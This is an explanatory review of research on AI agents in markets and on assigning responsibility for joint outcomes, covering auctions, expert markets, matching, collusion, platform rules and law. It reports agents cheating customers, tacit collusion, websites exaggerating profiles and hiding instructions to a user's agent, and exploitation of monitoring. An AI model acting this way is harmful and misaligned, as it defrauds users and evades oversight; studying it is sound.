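The total has risen because the third neighbour now gets a charge worth more than it costs. But the neighbours have lost their 3 euros of surplus, and the owner has gained 5. Efficiency, which is the total surplus as a share of the highest possible total, has risen from 87% to 100%. The personal prices are therefore better under a specification whose only goal is an efficient market. A designer who cares about the buyers has to include consumer surplus in the specification as well.

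Surplus also leaves out anyone who isn't trading. If the battery's fan keeps a fourth neighbour awake, and this neighbour would pay 3 euros per sale to avoid the noise, the net benefit is 7 euros with two sales and 6 with three, so the third sale does more harm than good.

Concentration is the extent to which a few sellers make most of the sales. It matters because a seller with few rivals can more easily raise prices. Copying makes concentration harder to measure among AI agents. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) describes a simulation in which 16 providers each had their planning skill copied once. Under one set of rules, every copy was a new independent supplier, so there were 32 suppliers. Under another, the original owners licensed the copies, and there were still 16. Under both sets of rules, the agents completed the same 64 tasks in exactly the same way.

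### Agents in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Stock exchanges and wholesale electricity markets work this way. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed in the laboratory that people who know only their own price limits soon trade close to the price at which supply equals demand.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. The 11 buyers had maximum prices from $0.75 to $3.25, and the 11 sellers had minimum prices over the same range. Supply equals demand at $2, and the highest possible surplus is $7.50 a round. The agents traded for five rounds of up to 300 turns, and the researchers ran the experiment ten times with each model. In the table, the price spread is the typical distance of trading prices from $2, as a percentage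 of $2.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily closer to the competitive price, and it did so more slowly than people. Agents mostly improved on the best available price one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between bids and offers had almost closed, so many rounds ended before they traded. Each tried to get the best price for itself, and together they lost a third or more of the possible surplus.

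Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have allowed more trades, but a market that takes longer to settle also wastes more. They did not design the experiment to compare model sizes, so the smaller model's lead may not hold elsewhere.

### Experts who know more than their customers

Unlike traders in a double auction, who know what they are buying, a driver with car trouble has to trust the mechanic about what needs fixing. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets where customers rely on experts in this way, using four expert agents and four customer agents, all running on GPT-5.1.

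Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big one costs 6 and fixes both. Experts can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for a big treatment after giving a small one. A customer who stays away receives 1.60.

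In single encounters without further rules, customers stayed away unless the experts were instructed to maximise both sides' joint earnings. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers came. The table compares these markets with an earlier laboratory experiment on people. Profits are averages per round.

| Experts | Big problems given the small treatment | Customers per active expert | Expert's profit | Customer's profit |
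|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 1.5 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| Agents with no stated objective | 99.8% | 3.0 | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| Agents maximising their own profit | 100% | 3.2 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Agents told to be fair | 2% | 3.9 | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| Agents maximising joint profit | 6% | 3.5 | −0.82 | 6.23 |

The first two kinds of agent cheated on nearly every big problem, but their customers still earned more than the customers of human experts because the agents charged less. Sales were also far more concentrated, with the average active expert serving three of the four customers. Telling experts to care about their customers almost ended this kind of fraud, but the experts then made no profit or lost money, so a business would not keep such an agent for long.

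Market rules had less predictable effects on agents than on people. One rule let customers see which treatment they received and made the expert charge the matching price. In theory, an honest expert can then stand out by setting prices that remove any gain from cheating. Prices of 3 and 7, for example, earn the expert 1 on either treatment. The rule raised efficiency from 13% to 34% among people but lowered it from 47% to 9% among agents with no stated objective. The two groups' figures have different baselines, so only the direction of change is comparable. Erlei and Meub found that the agent customers looked at price levels and ignored the expert's margins.

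A liability rule, which required experts to solve the customer's problem, worked better. It brought every customer into the market, even in one-time encounters. Experts still overcharged, but overcharging moves money from customer to expert without wasting any.

### Matching and search

Some markets, such as the assignment of pupils to schools, have no prices. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents represent five applicants and five schools (or employers, or nurseries). The agents either negotiated freely or used one of five established matching rules.

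Under the rule called deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no one has to apply again. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, the result is stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to the match they got. With this rule, at least 86% of the results were stable in every setting. When agents negotiated in random pairs instead, the figure never exceeded 60%. Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and in a few settings it did as well as the rule.

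An applicant's best strategy under deferred acceptance is to rank schools honestly. Agents submitted honest rankings about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. Under the "Boston" rule, where schools' acceptances are final from the first round, lying can help an applicant. Agents often lied under this rule, and many of them got a better match by doing so.

This is encouraging for designers who can make honesty the best strategy, but the agents may have succeeded partly because they had already learned about the rule from textbooks. Agents sometimes named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. They would not have that advantage with a newly invented rule. Wording also mattered, since GPT-5.2 agents were less honest when the same problem was described as a job market.

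An agent also has to find the right seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants and contractors, question the businesses' agents, and pay. With ideal search, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. The marketplace might reduce this advantage by holding all proposals for a minute and showing them together in random order.

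### Tacit collusion

Sellers can also keep prices high without any agreement, because they have learned that price cuts reduce their profits over time. This is called tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations split 100 customers a day equally and make 4 euros on each, so each station earns 200 euros a day. If one cuts its price and makes 3 euros per customer, it wins all 100 customers and earns 300 euros that day. The next day the other station matches the cut, and from then on both earn 150 euros a day. Two days of matched prices cancel the first station's extra 100 euros, and every day after that it earns 50 euros less than it did before the cut.

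*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews simulations in which independent pricing algorithms, and later language models, reached prices above the competitive level. Erlei and Meub also cite a 2026 study by Deshpande and Jacobson in which language-model agents deciding how much to produce tended towards tacit collusion. The field evidence from German petrol stations concerns older software.

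Some of the research that Hadfield and Koh review suggests that high prices can also result from a lack of experimentation, since an algorithm that rarely tries a low price may never learn that it is profitable. Forcing the algorithms to experiment more moved prices towards the competitive level.

Struski and colleagues add that a price above the competitive level is evidence of collusion only if agents that don't collude would reach that level. In their final round, GPT-5.4 mini's prices averaged 13 cents above the competitive level and GPT-5.4's averaged 18 cents below it. Agrawal and colleagues had interpreted repeated one-cent price cuts as another sign of collusion, but Struski and colleagues found one-cent steps throughout their own markets and consider them ambiguous. Agents also don't always keep prices high. The four expert agents in Erlei and Meub's markets undercut each other until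 their prices fell below those set by humans. Simulations show that tacit collusion between agents is possible, but to infer it from prices alone, a regulator would first need a tested benchmark for the prices agents set when they compete normally.

### Websites that rewrite their profiles

In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who compete through how they describe themselves. They simulated a market of 100 websites, each with an agent that submits a short profile. A user's agent reads the profiles, chooses a few websites, and only then sees their documents. The researchers replayed 9,771 real search requests in their original order, and all the agents ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash.

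Ten of the websites could rewrite their profiles after each day's requests, using only their own records. They could add claims supported by their past results or unsupported claims. Their documents never changed, so rewriting a profile could not improve what a website delivered.

After 60 days, the ten websites had 48.6% more exposure, a measure of how prominently their documents appeared in the final answers. The quality of website selection had fallen by 1.25 points on a 100-point scale. The profiles hardly changed in the last 20 days, so the market had settled in this worse state. Websites had little reason to remove unsupported claims, because these could still win selections. In a 30-day comparison of five strategies for rewriting profiles, only this strategy clearly helped the websites, and it was also the only one that hurt users.

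### Credit and withhold

To correct this, Guo and colleagues designed a rule for the platform, called Delivery-Evidence Credit:

1. When a request arrives, the platform looks up comparable earlier requests.
2. If an earlier answer cited a website's documents, and those documents also seem relevant now, the platform attaches this evidence to the website's profile. This is the credit.
3. The user's agent chooses websites from the profiles and the attached evidence.
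4. The platform removes a chosen website if it has changed its profile since registration, has been chosen at least twice for comparable requests, and has never been cited for them. This is the withholding.
5. The platform fills at most one of the freed places, with the next website on the agent's list that has a past citation.
6. Once the answer is complete, the platform records which websites it cited. Each website sees only its own results and can use them for its next rewrite.

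One request was about the history of golf tourism in Spain. The user's agent chose Academia.edu, which had added research and sustainability to its profile, but answers to similar requests had repeatedly not cited it. The platform replaced it with the *Guardian*, which an earlier answer about Spanish golf courses had cited.

| Version | Selection quality | Exposure of the ten websites | Welfare gain |
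|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 5.11 | 0 |
| Rewriting, no rule | 50.66 | 7.60 | 0 |
| Rewriting with withholding only | 50.87 | 7.14 | −0.02 |
| Rewriting with credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 | +0.78 |
| Rewriting with both | 52.80 | 7.34 | +2.01 |

Withholding alone did little because it freed places but didn't help find better websites to fill them. With both parts of the rule, the share of unsupported claims at the end was 43.8% lower than without the rule, and the ten websites kept about 90% of the exposure they had gained.

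### What the welfare gain measures

The last column combines quality S and exposure V into one score:

G = (S − 50.66) + λ(V − 7.60)

where λ = (51.91 − 50.66)/(7.60 − 5.11), or about 0.5. The full rule raised quality by 2.14 points and lowered exposure by 0.26 compared with unrestricted rewriting, so G is 2.14 − 0.13 = 2.01.

The weight λ is the rate at which rewriting traded quality for exposure. This choice guarantees that fixed profiles and unrestricted rewriting get the same score, so G cannot show whether rewriting did harm overall. Nobody asked users whether one unit of a website's exposure is worth half a point of quality to them.

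The score also leaves out the other 90 websites. Each answer has a fixed amount of exposure, so the ten websites gained exposure that others lost. Guo and colleagues report that their rule still ranks first when the exposure of all websites counts.

Other comparisons depend less on how the measures are weighted. The rule beat fixed profiles on both measures, so it scores higher than they do with any positive weights. It also beat every other alternative tested as long as quality had at least 32.9% of the weight. Two more full replays gave gains of 1.31 and 1.58, so the benefit recurs, but the gain of 2.01 is at the high end. The quality score is itself a proxy, because a language model judged which documents were relevant and no user reported whether an answer had helped.

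### Gaming the rule

Websites would adapt to the rule as well. The platform withholds selections only from websites that have changed their profiles, so a website could exaggerate in its first profile and never change it. A website could also keep adding new topics, since each one allows two failures before the platform acts. New websites have no citations to earn them credit, and the simulation cannot show how they would fare because it used the same 100 websites throughout.

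Guo and colleagues tested some tougher tactics. Hiding instructions to the user's agent in a profile was the most profitable strategy without the rule, but it stopped being profitable once the platform intervened. When websites could also rewrite their documents, the rule still gave users the best selection, but the websites kept less of their exposure (5.42, compared with 6.94 without the rule).

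The platform is another weak point, because it holds the full record and decides which earlier requests are comparable. The simulated platform has no interests of its own, but a real one may sell advertising or own some of the websites. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the details of a market's monitoring secret from the agents in it, so that the agents can't exploit those details. That secrecy would also make it hard for a website to tell whether the platform was treating it fairly. An outside auditor with access to the record could check this without telling the websites how to cheat.

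### Making agents bear the costs they cause

A tax can reduce harm to others by charging the agent that causes it, like the toll at the fast charging station. Tomašev and colleagues apply this to a shared database. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so they propose a fee that rises with the similarity between a new entry and existing ones. An entry that was 95% redundant would cost much more to add than new, verifiable information. But similarity is only a rough measure of harm, because two independent reports of the same fault are similar and still useful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable.

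They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage spam and rapid haggling. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, and deposits that an agent loses if an overseer finds it malicious or negligent.

To set a tax or subsidy, the designer has to know how agents will respond to it. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) describes a two-phase method for learning this. The designer first searches for the smallest payment that makes an agent choose each action. A household on the street might accept 40 cents to move its charging out of the cheap hours but refuse 20, then accept 30 but refuse 25, until the offers close in on 28. In the second phase, the designer uses these payments to steer the agent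 and learns which actions give the best total result.

Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible welfare then shrinks towards zero, provided that the agent learns to do well under whatever payments it is offered and that every situation comes up often enough. A household agent that refused 30 cents in the hope of being offered 50 would mislead the search. In a small simulation, a fixed subsidy for a cleaner route reduced pollution and raised welfare.

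Helou's payments go to the agent that would otherwise cause the harm, whereas a tax would charge that agent. Both can produce the same total surplus, but they distribute it in opposite ways.

### Sandbox economies

Rules like these are easier to enforce if agents trade in a market of their own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be planned or unplanned, and more or less open to the human economy. On the current path, they expect an unplanned, open one, which in practice means that agents take part in the human economy. A crash like the one in 2010 could then spread to the rest of the economy.

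One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose two assistants try to book the same holiday flat for the same week. One gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. If prices in the agents' market collapsed, the exchange controls would slow the spread of losses to people's savings.

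Agents are useful only if they affect the outside world, but every connection to that world is also a route for harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem in *Distributional AGI Safety*. No single company can keep the agents' economy separate, because the degree of separation depends on what everyone does. A separate currency would not address differences in agents' capabilities. In early studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite, more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and frequent negotiation could turn small advantages into large ones. The sandbox economy is a framework for thinking about such choices, illustrated with scenarios rather than experimental results.

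### Effects on the real economy

Experimenters can calculate surplus because they decide what each good is worth to each agent. In a real market, economists can't observe the most a buyer would have paid, so they estimate it from how purchases change with price.

Agents make economic effects harder to measure because their purchases may not match what their users want. Hadfield and Koh explain that such mistakes barely change prices if each consumer has little effect on the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents share a bias, such as a preference for the first proposal, prices will partly reflect the bias. An economist who used those purchases to estimate consumer surplus would mistake the agents' bias for their users' preferences.

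Guo and colleagues offer some evidence of how active agents already are. They cite a report that web requests from AI agents and agentic browsers grew nearly eightyfold in one year. They also mention Airbyte, a software company that nearly tripled its visibility in ChatGPT by optimising for AI search and won a $100,000 deal as a result. Neither figure measures surplus, and the deal may have come at a rival's expense.

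The petrol-station research came closer, as it measured margins for whole local markets. A marketplace could admit language-model agents one city at a time, in random order, and record prices, refunds, complaints and each seller's share of sales before and after. Refunds and complaints would help reveal the kind of fraud that Erlei and Meub found, which falling prices could otherwise hide.

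## How can responsibility for a joint outcome be divided?

We can measure a harm without knowing who should be held responsible for it. After the blackout, the family of the resident on the ventilator could blame the 100 households, the maker of the charging agents or the grid company, and each could truthfully reply that others had contributed too. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

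### Kinds of responsibility

A party causes an outcome if its actions help to bring it about. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, start from a slightly different question, which is whether a party could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They then add further conditions:

| Term | Conditions | Who it might fit on the street |
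|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Could have prevented the outcome | The grid company, which could have capped every charger at 3 kW |
| Blameworthy | Could have prevented it and knew enough to do so | The company, if it knew the cars would charge together |
| Accountable | Blameworthy, and had the task of preventing it | The company, if keeping the load below 400 kW was its job |
| Sanctionable | Blameworthy, and broke a rule that carries a penalty | The company, if a regulator fines avoidable blackouts |

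These terms all concern something that has already happened, whereas a duty to prevent concerns the future and makes sense only for a party that can carry it out. Yazdanpanah and colleagues give the example of two driverless cars approaching a crossing. Neither car controls the other, so neither can guarantee that both get across safely, and only the pair can take on that task. If they crash, each is responsible separately, since either could have stopped. A car that misjudged the other's speed may escape blame, unless it knew that stopping would be safe whatever the other's speed.

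Preventing the blackout would have required at least 58 households on the street to wait. Under this definition, no household is responsible by itself, although any group of 58 is.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that whoever delegates a task can still be accountable for choosing an unsuitable delegate. A household, for example, may have to answer for its choice of agent even when the agent made the decision.

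### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed and knew, rather than blaming only the person at the top or everyone as a group.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines also create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Once a machine has learned from experience, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do.

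One reply is that whoever chose to deploy the machine is to blame for taking the risk, just as a person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame even if they can't predict which child it will bite. This reply works well when one operator deploys one risky system, but it is weaker in the street example, where each household deployed an agent that was harmless by itself. The grid company is easier to fault, since it could find out how many chargers shared the transformer.

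Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human takes the blame, which shields the technology from it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had believed that a valve was closed. The light on their control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. On the street, the person most likely to be in this position is a technician on call that night, who would have been unable to see the load or pause the chargers.

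### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a scale of responsibility from 0 to 1. Classing a household as either responsible or not seems too crude. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them contributed to it.

Their solution is to ask how much else would have to change before one party's act became decisive. If the smallest number of such changes is k, the party's degree of responsibility is

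1/(k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. A party whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose a smaller transformer serves five homes and can supply only two cars at once. If exactly three cars are charging, any one of them could have prevented the overload by not charging, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all five are charging, two others would have to stop before any one car could prevent the overload by stopping, so each has a degree of 1/3.

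The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, instead divides a single total among the parties. A car's share is the chance that it would be the one to push the load above the limit if the cars started charging in random order. Here that is always the third car to start, so each car's share is 1/3 with three cars and 1/5 with five.

| Cars charging | Degree of responsibility, each | Sum of degrees | Shapley value, each | Sum of values |
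|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, where 2 are safe | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5, where 2 are safe | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 100, where 42 are safe | 1/58 | 1.72 | 1/100 | 1 |

The degrees need not sum to one because each describes how close one car came to being decisive, and several cars can be decisive at once. This makes them useful for finding parties that could have prevented the harm, but not for splitting a repair bill. Shapley values can split the bill, but a share of 1/3 doesn't show that each of the three owners could have prevented the overload on their own.

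The result also depends on which acts the analyst includes. If the model includes the grid company's decision not to cap the chargers, that decision has a degree of responsibility of 1, since a cap alone would have prevented the blackout. The same is true of a firm's choice of charging rule if the firm wrote the rule for all 100 agents and could have used one that staggered the cars. If the analyst leaves out both decisions, the households look like the only responsible parties.

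Neither measure handles differences in the size of contributions well. Chockler and Halpern imagine two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have held if either person had stayed away. They suggest weighting each act by its size. This weighting still gives both people a degree of 1, although it would give 0.9 and 0.1 if the porch could hold only 99 pounds.

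Some evidence suggests that people reason similarly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' answers better than two alternatives, including a simple test of whether the result depended on the member being judged.

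### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by taking into account what the agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10.

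Suppose one of the five charging agents sees a 10% chance that exactly two other cars will charge, a 10% chance that all four will, and an 80% chance that at most one will. Its degree of blame is

0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 0 ≈ 0.13

If all five cars do charge, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3. An investigator might object that the agent should have expected all five to charge, since the homes had the same prices. If it had expected this, its degree of blame would also be 1/3. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same dispute in the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer may argue that blame depends on what the doctor should have known. If a charging agent had no access to its neighbours' plans, the same question applies to whoever decided what data it would receive.

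A high degree of blame doesn't prove that anyone acted wrongly, because Chockler and Halpern's definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. For example, a nurse who had to leave at 4 a.m. may have had no other hours in which to charge. The Shapley value leaves out both of these, as well as what the agent knew.

### Decisions that leave nobody responsible, or several people

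Sometimes the decision procedure itself determines how many parties are responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call a party responsible if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. When two or more parties are responsible, they speak of diffusion of responsibility. (This is a property of the procedure, unlike the behaviour that Srinivasan and colleagues observed in agent teams.)

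Suppose a household agent can request a charging slot, and the grid company's agent then approves or refuses it:

| What happens | Result | Who could have prevented the result |
|---|---|---|
| The company's agent approves a request | The car charges | Both agents |
| The company's agent refuses a request | The car doesn't charge | The company's agent |
| The household agent makes no request | The car doesn't charge | Neither agent |

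In the last row, neither agent could have guaranteed that the car would charge. If the household agent had asked, the company's agent might have refused, and the company's agent had no request to approve. This result may look wrong, because the household agent never asked. The definition is strict, and under a looser one the household agent would be responsible for not trying.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure that never leaves several parties responsible must be an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, every course of events reaches a point where a single party can choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two parties, one must have that power from the start. A shared veto, which protects against one party's mistakes, therefore makes several parties responsible for whatever passes.

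The proof covers procedures with no randomness, in which the parties act in turn and know all earlier moves. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, none can prevent the result alone, so by the same definition nobody is responsible for it. The street is similar because its 100 agents chose separately.

A designer who wants one party to be clearly responsible can give it the final decision, as with the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. This makes it easier to tell who decided but removes a check on that party.

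### Can the group itself be responsible?

If no household is responsible alone, the street as a whole might be. Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency, discusses swarms of AI agents in an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*. He says that any agent, including a group, must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment in pursuit of them. Companies and states can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not. The street didn't meet them on the night of the blackout either, for much the same reasons that it failed Miehling and colleagues' test.

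A group can outperform its members without being an agent. List describes a study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller invented a student who answered each exam question with the class's most common answer. This imaginary student scored much better than the average real student, but had no goals and did nothing. An operator therefore can't conclude that a swarm is a group agent just because it solves problems its members cannot.

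Moral responsibility also requires more than agency. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Philip Pettit say the group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and have control over which one it takes.

List suggests corporations as a template for closing responsibility gaps. A company can be liable even when none of its staff is, whereas nobody answers for an avalanche. (How the law treats AI systems is a separate matter.)

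Some philosophers deny that a company can be morally responsible. Manuel Velasquez argued in the 1980s that a company's acts are really the acts of its members, so the members bear the moral responsibility. A related worry is that blaming the group lets guilty individuals escape. List and Pettit reply that a group and its members can both be responsible.

A more practical objection, which List leaves open, is that it is unclear how anyone would punish a swarm. A court can take a company's assets, but a swarm may have none. Deleting its agents may achieve little if the operator can start new copies. When one operator runs the whole swarm, it is simpler to hold that operator responsible. Group responsibility would be more useful for a swarm with many owners, but it is also hardest to find anything to sanction in that case.

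### Finding the step that went wrong

Before dividing responsibility for a failure, an investigator has to find out what happened. Ordinary software often stops with an error message, but agents can fail silently and deliver a wrong answer, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the agent and step that caused a failure.

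For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs in a test set called Who&When. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The experts spent 84 hours on this and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Automated methods identified the correct agent at most 53.5% of the time and the correct step at most 14.2% of the time.

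Newer models do considerably better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find the decisive step in each of a subset of the Who&When logs. They found it in 43–52% of the shorter logs and 25–39% of the longer ones. The percentages imply that there were only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so small differences between models mean little.

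Other researchers built specialised methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace how errors spread from step to step, then judge which correction would have made the run succeed. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to combine evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler program that learns which words and text fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same log.

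| Method | Failures | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs | 32.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj, another test set | 63.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors planted by researchers | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | 27.1% |

Liao and colleagues ran their method on GPT-4o, an older model, and it did about as well as the recent models did by just reading the logs. They did not compare it with those models.

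The 90.9% is a poor guide to performance on real failures. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on 218 natural failures, it found the right step in only about a quarter of them, and Jiang and colleagues' method found it in 18.8%. Planted errors may leave clues in the wording that natural ones lack. The planted set was also much larger, with 6,257 failures, which gave the methods more to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason for the drop.

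Zheng and colleagues found signs that small models contain more information about failures than appears in their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of a model with 7 billion parameters. The probe found the right step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. But only the probe was trained on labelled failures, which may explain some of the difference.

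### What logs can establish

Accuracy also depends on what the logs contain. Who&When records what agents produced but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from these records. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 natural failures with full records, from which Duan and colleagues drew their natural failures. An automated investigator found the right step in 17% of TraceElephant cases with outputs alone, 30% with the full records, and 33% when it could also rerun the system from a suspicious step.

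A complete log can show which agent did what, in what order and with what information. Rerunning the system with one step corrected can provide evidence that the step mattered. But language models don't always give the same answer, so one successful rerun may be luck. The investigator should therefore run both the original and corrected versions several times.

A log alone isn't enough to determine which of several contributors to blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 5. Correcting either step would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects step 3, the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues' rule selects step 5, because until then the system could still have recovered. Both rules fit the same log, and a program that assigns blame can score well under one and badly under the other. The choice between them depends on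 what each agent's task was and how far the first was entitled to rely on the second.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites an analysis of more than 1,600 records, which found that poor coordination and flaws in system design were as harmful as individual models' errors. On the street, none of the household agents made a decisive error, because no single change to their decisions would have prevented the blackout.

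An investigator could find the cause by combining all 100 logs with the transformer's limit, but those logs belong to 100 households. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) distinguishes a swarm with one owner from agents that belong to many people and organisations. When there are many owners, Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by the joint result can reach anybody with the authority to put it right. On the street, whoever held that authority would need the power to collect the logs and to change how the cars charge the next night.

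## Who answers for the whole in law and in organisations?

Courts already hold part of that authority. They can order companies to hand over records and pay for harm, provided someone sues the right party. Suppose the resident on the ventilator survives the blackout with a brain injury and needs money for lifelong care. The resident could sue the households, the makers of their charging agents or the grid company. The details differ between countries, and much of the legal writing on AI agents concerns American common law.

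### Agency and contract

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who drafted a leading American summary of agency law. DeMott argues that AI agents are tools, because they are not persons and have no legal capacity. The household is therefore the buyer when its charging agent buys electricity.

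This rule settles who pays for the electricity, but it gives the resident no claim against the neighbours, with whom the resident has no contract. The resident probably has a contract with an electricity company, but it may limit what the company owes for a power cut.

Parts of agency law could still apply to tools. If a company leads customers to believe that someone may act for it, the company is bound by what that person agrees to. Mik doubts that this rule helps much with software, since customers may not think of a company's bot as separate from the company. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal treated a chatbot as part of the airline's website. The rule is even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other, because it depends on what the other party reasonably believed.

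Another rule treats a principal as knowing the important facts that its agent knows. In the example of the street with a meter on the transformer, the grid company would count as knowing about the 800 kW load from 3 a.m., when its pricing agent received the reading. The households would not, because their agents did not receive it. Mik urges caution here because it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows". A logged meter reading would be much easier to prove.

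### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the resident has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm. Causation looks like the main obstacle to suing a single household, because the transformer would have been overloaded even without that household's car.

The third *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, addresses this problem. In one of its examples, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. No one person's push was enough to move the car, but any two were, so it would have rolled off even if one of them had not leaned on it. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes. By the same reasoning, each of the 100 charging cars could count as a cause of the blackout.

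The claim against the households would probably fail anyway, because they weren't careless. They used an ordinary product as its maker intended and couldn't see the load. Joint liability doesn't help, because it applies only when each wrongdoer is already liable. It then lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of them, who can recover shares from the others. Courts can also hold people liable for carrying out a common plan, but the households didn't have one.

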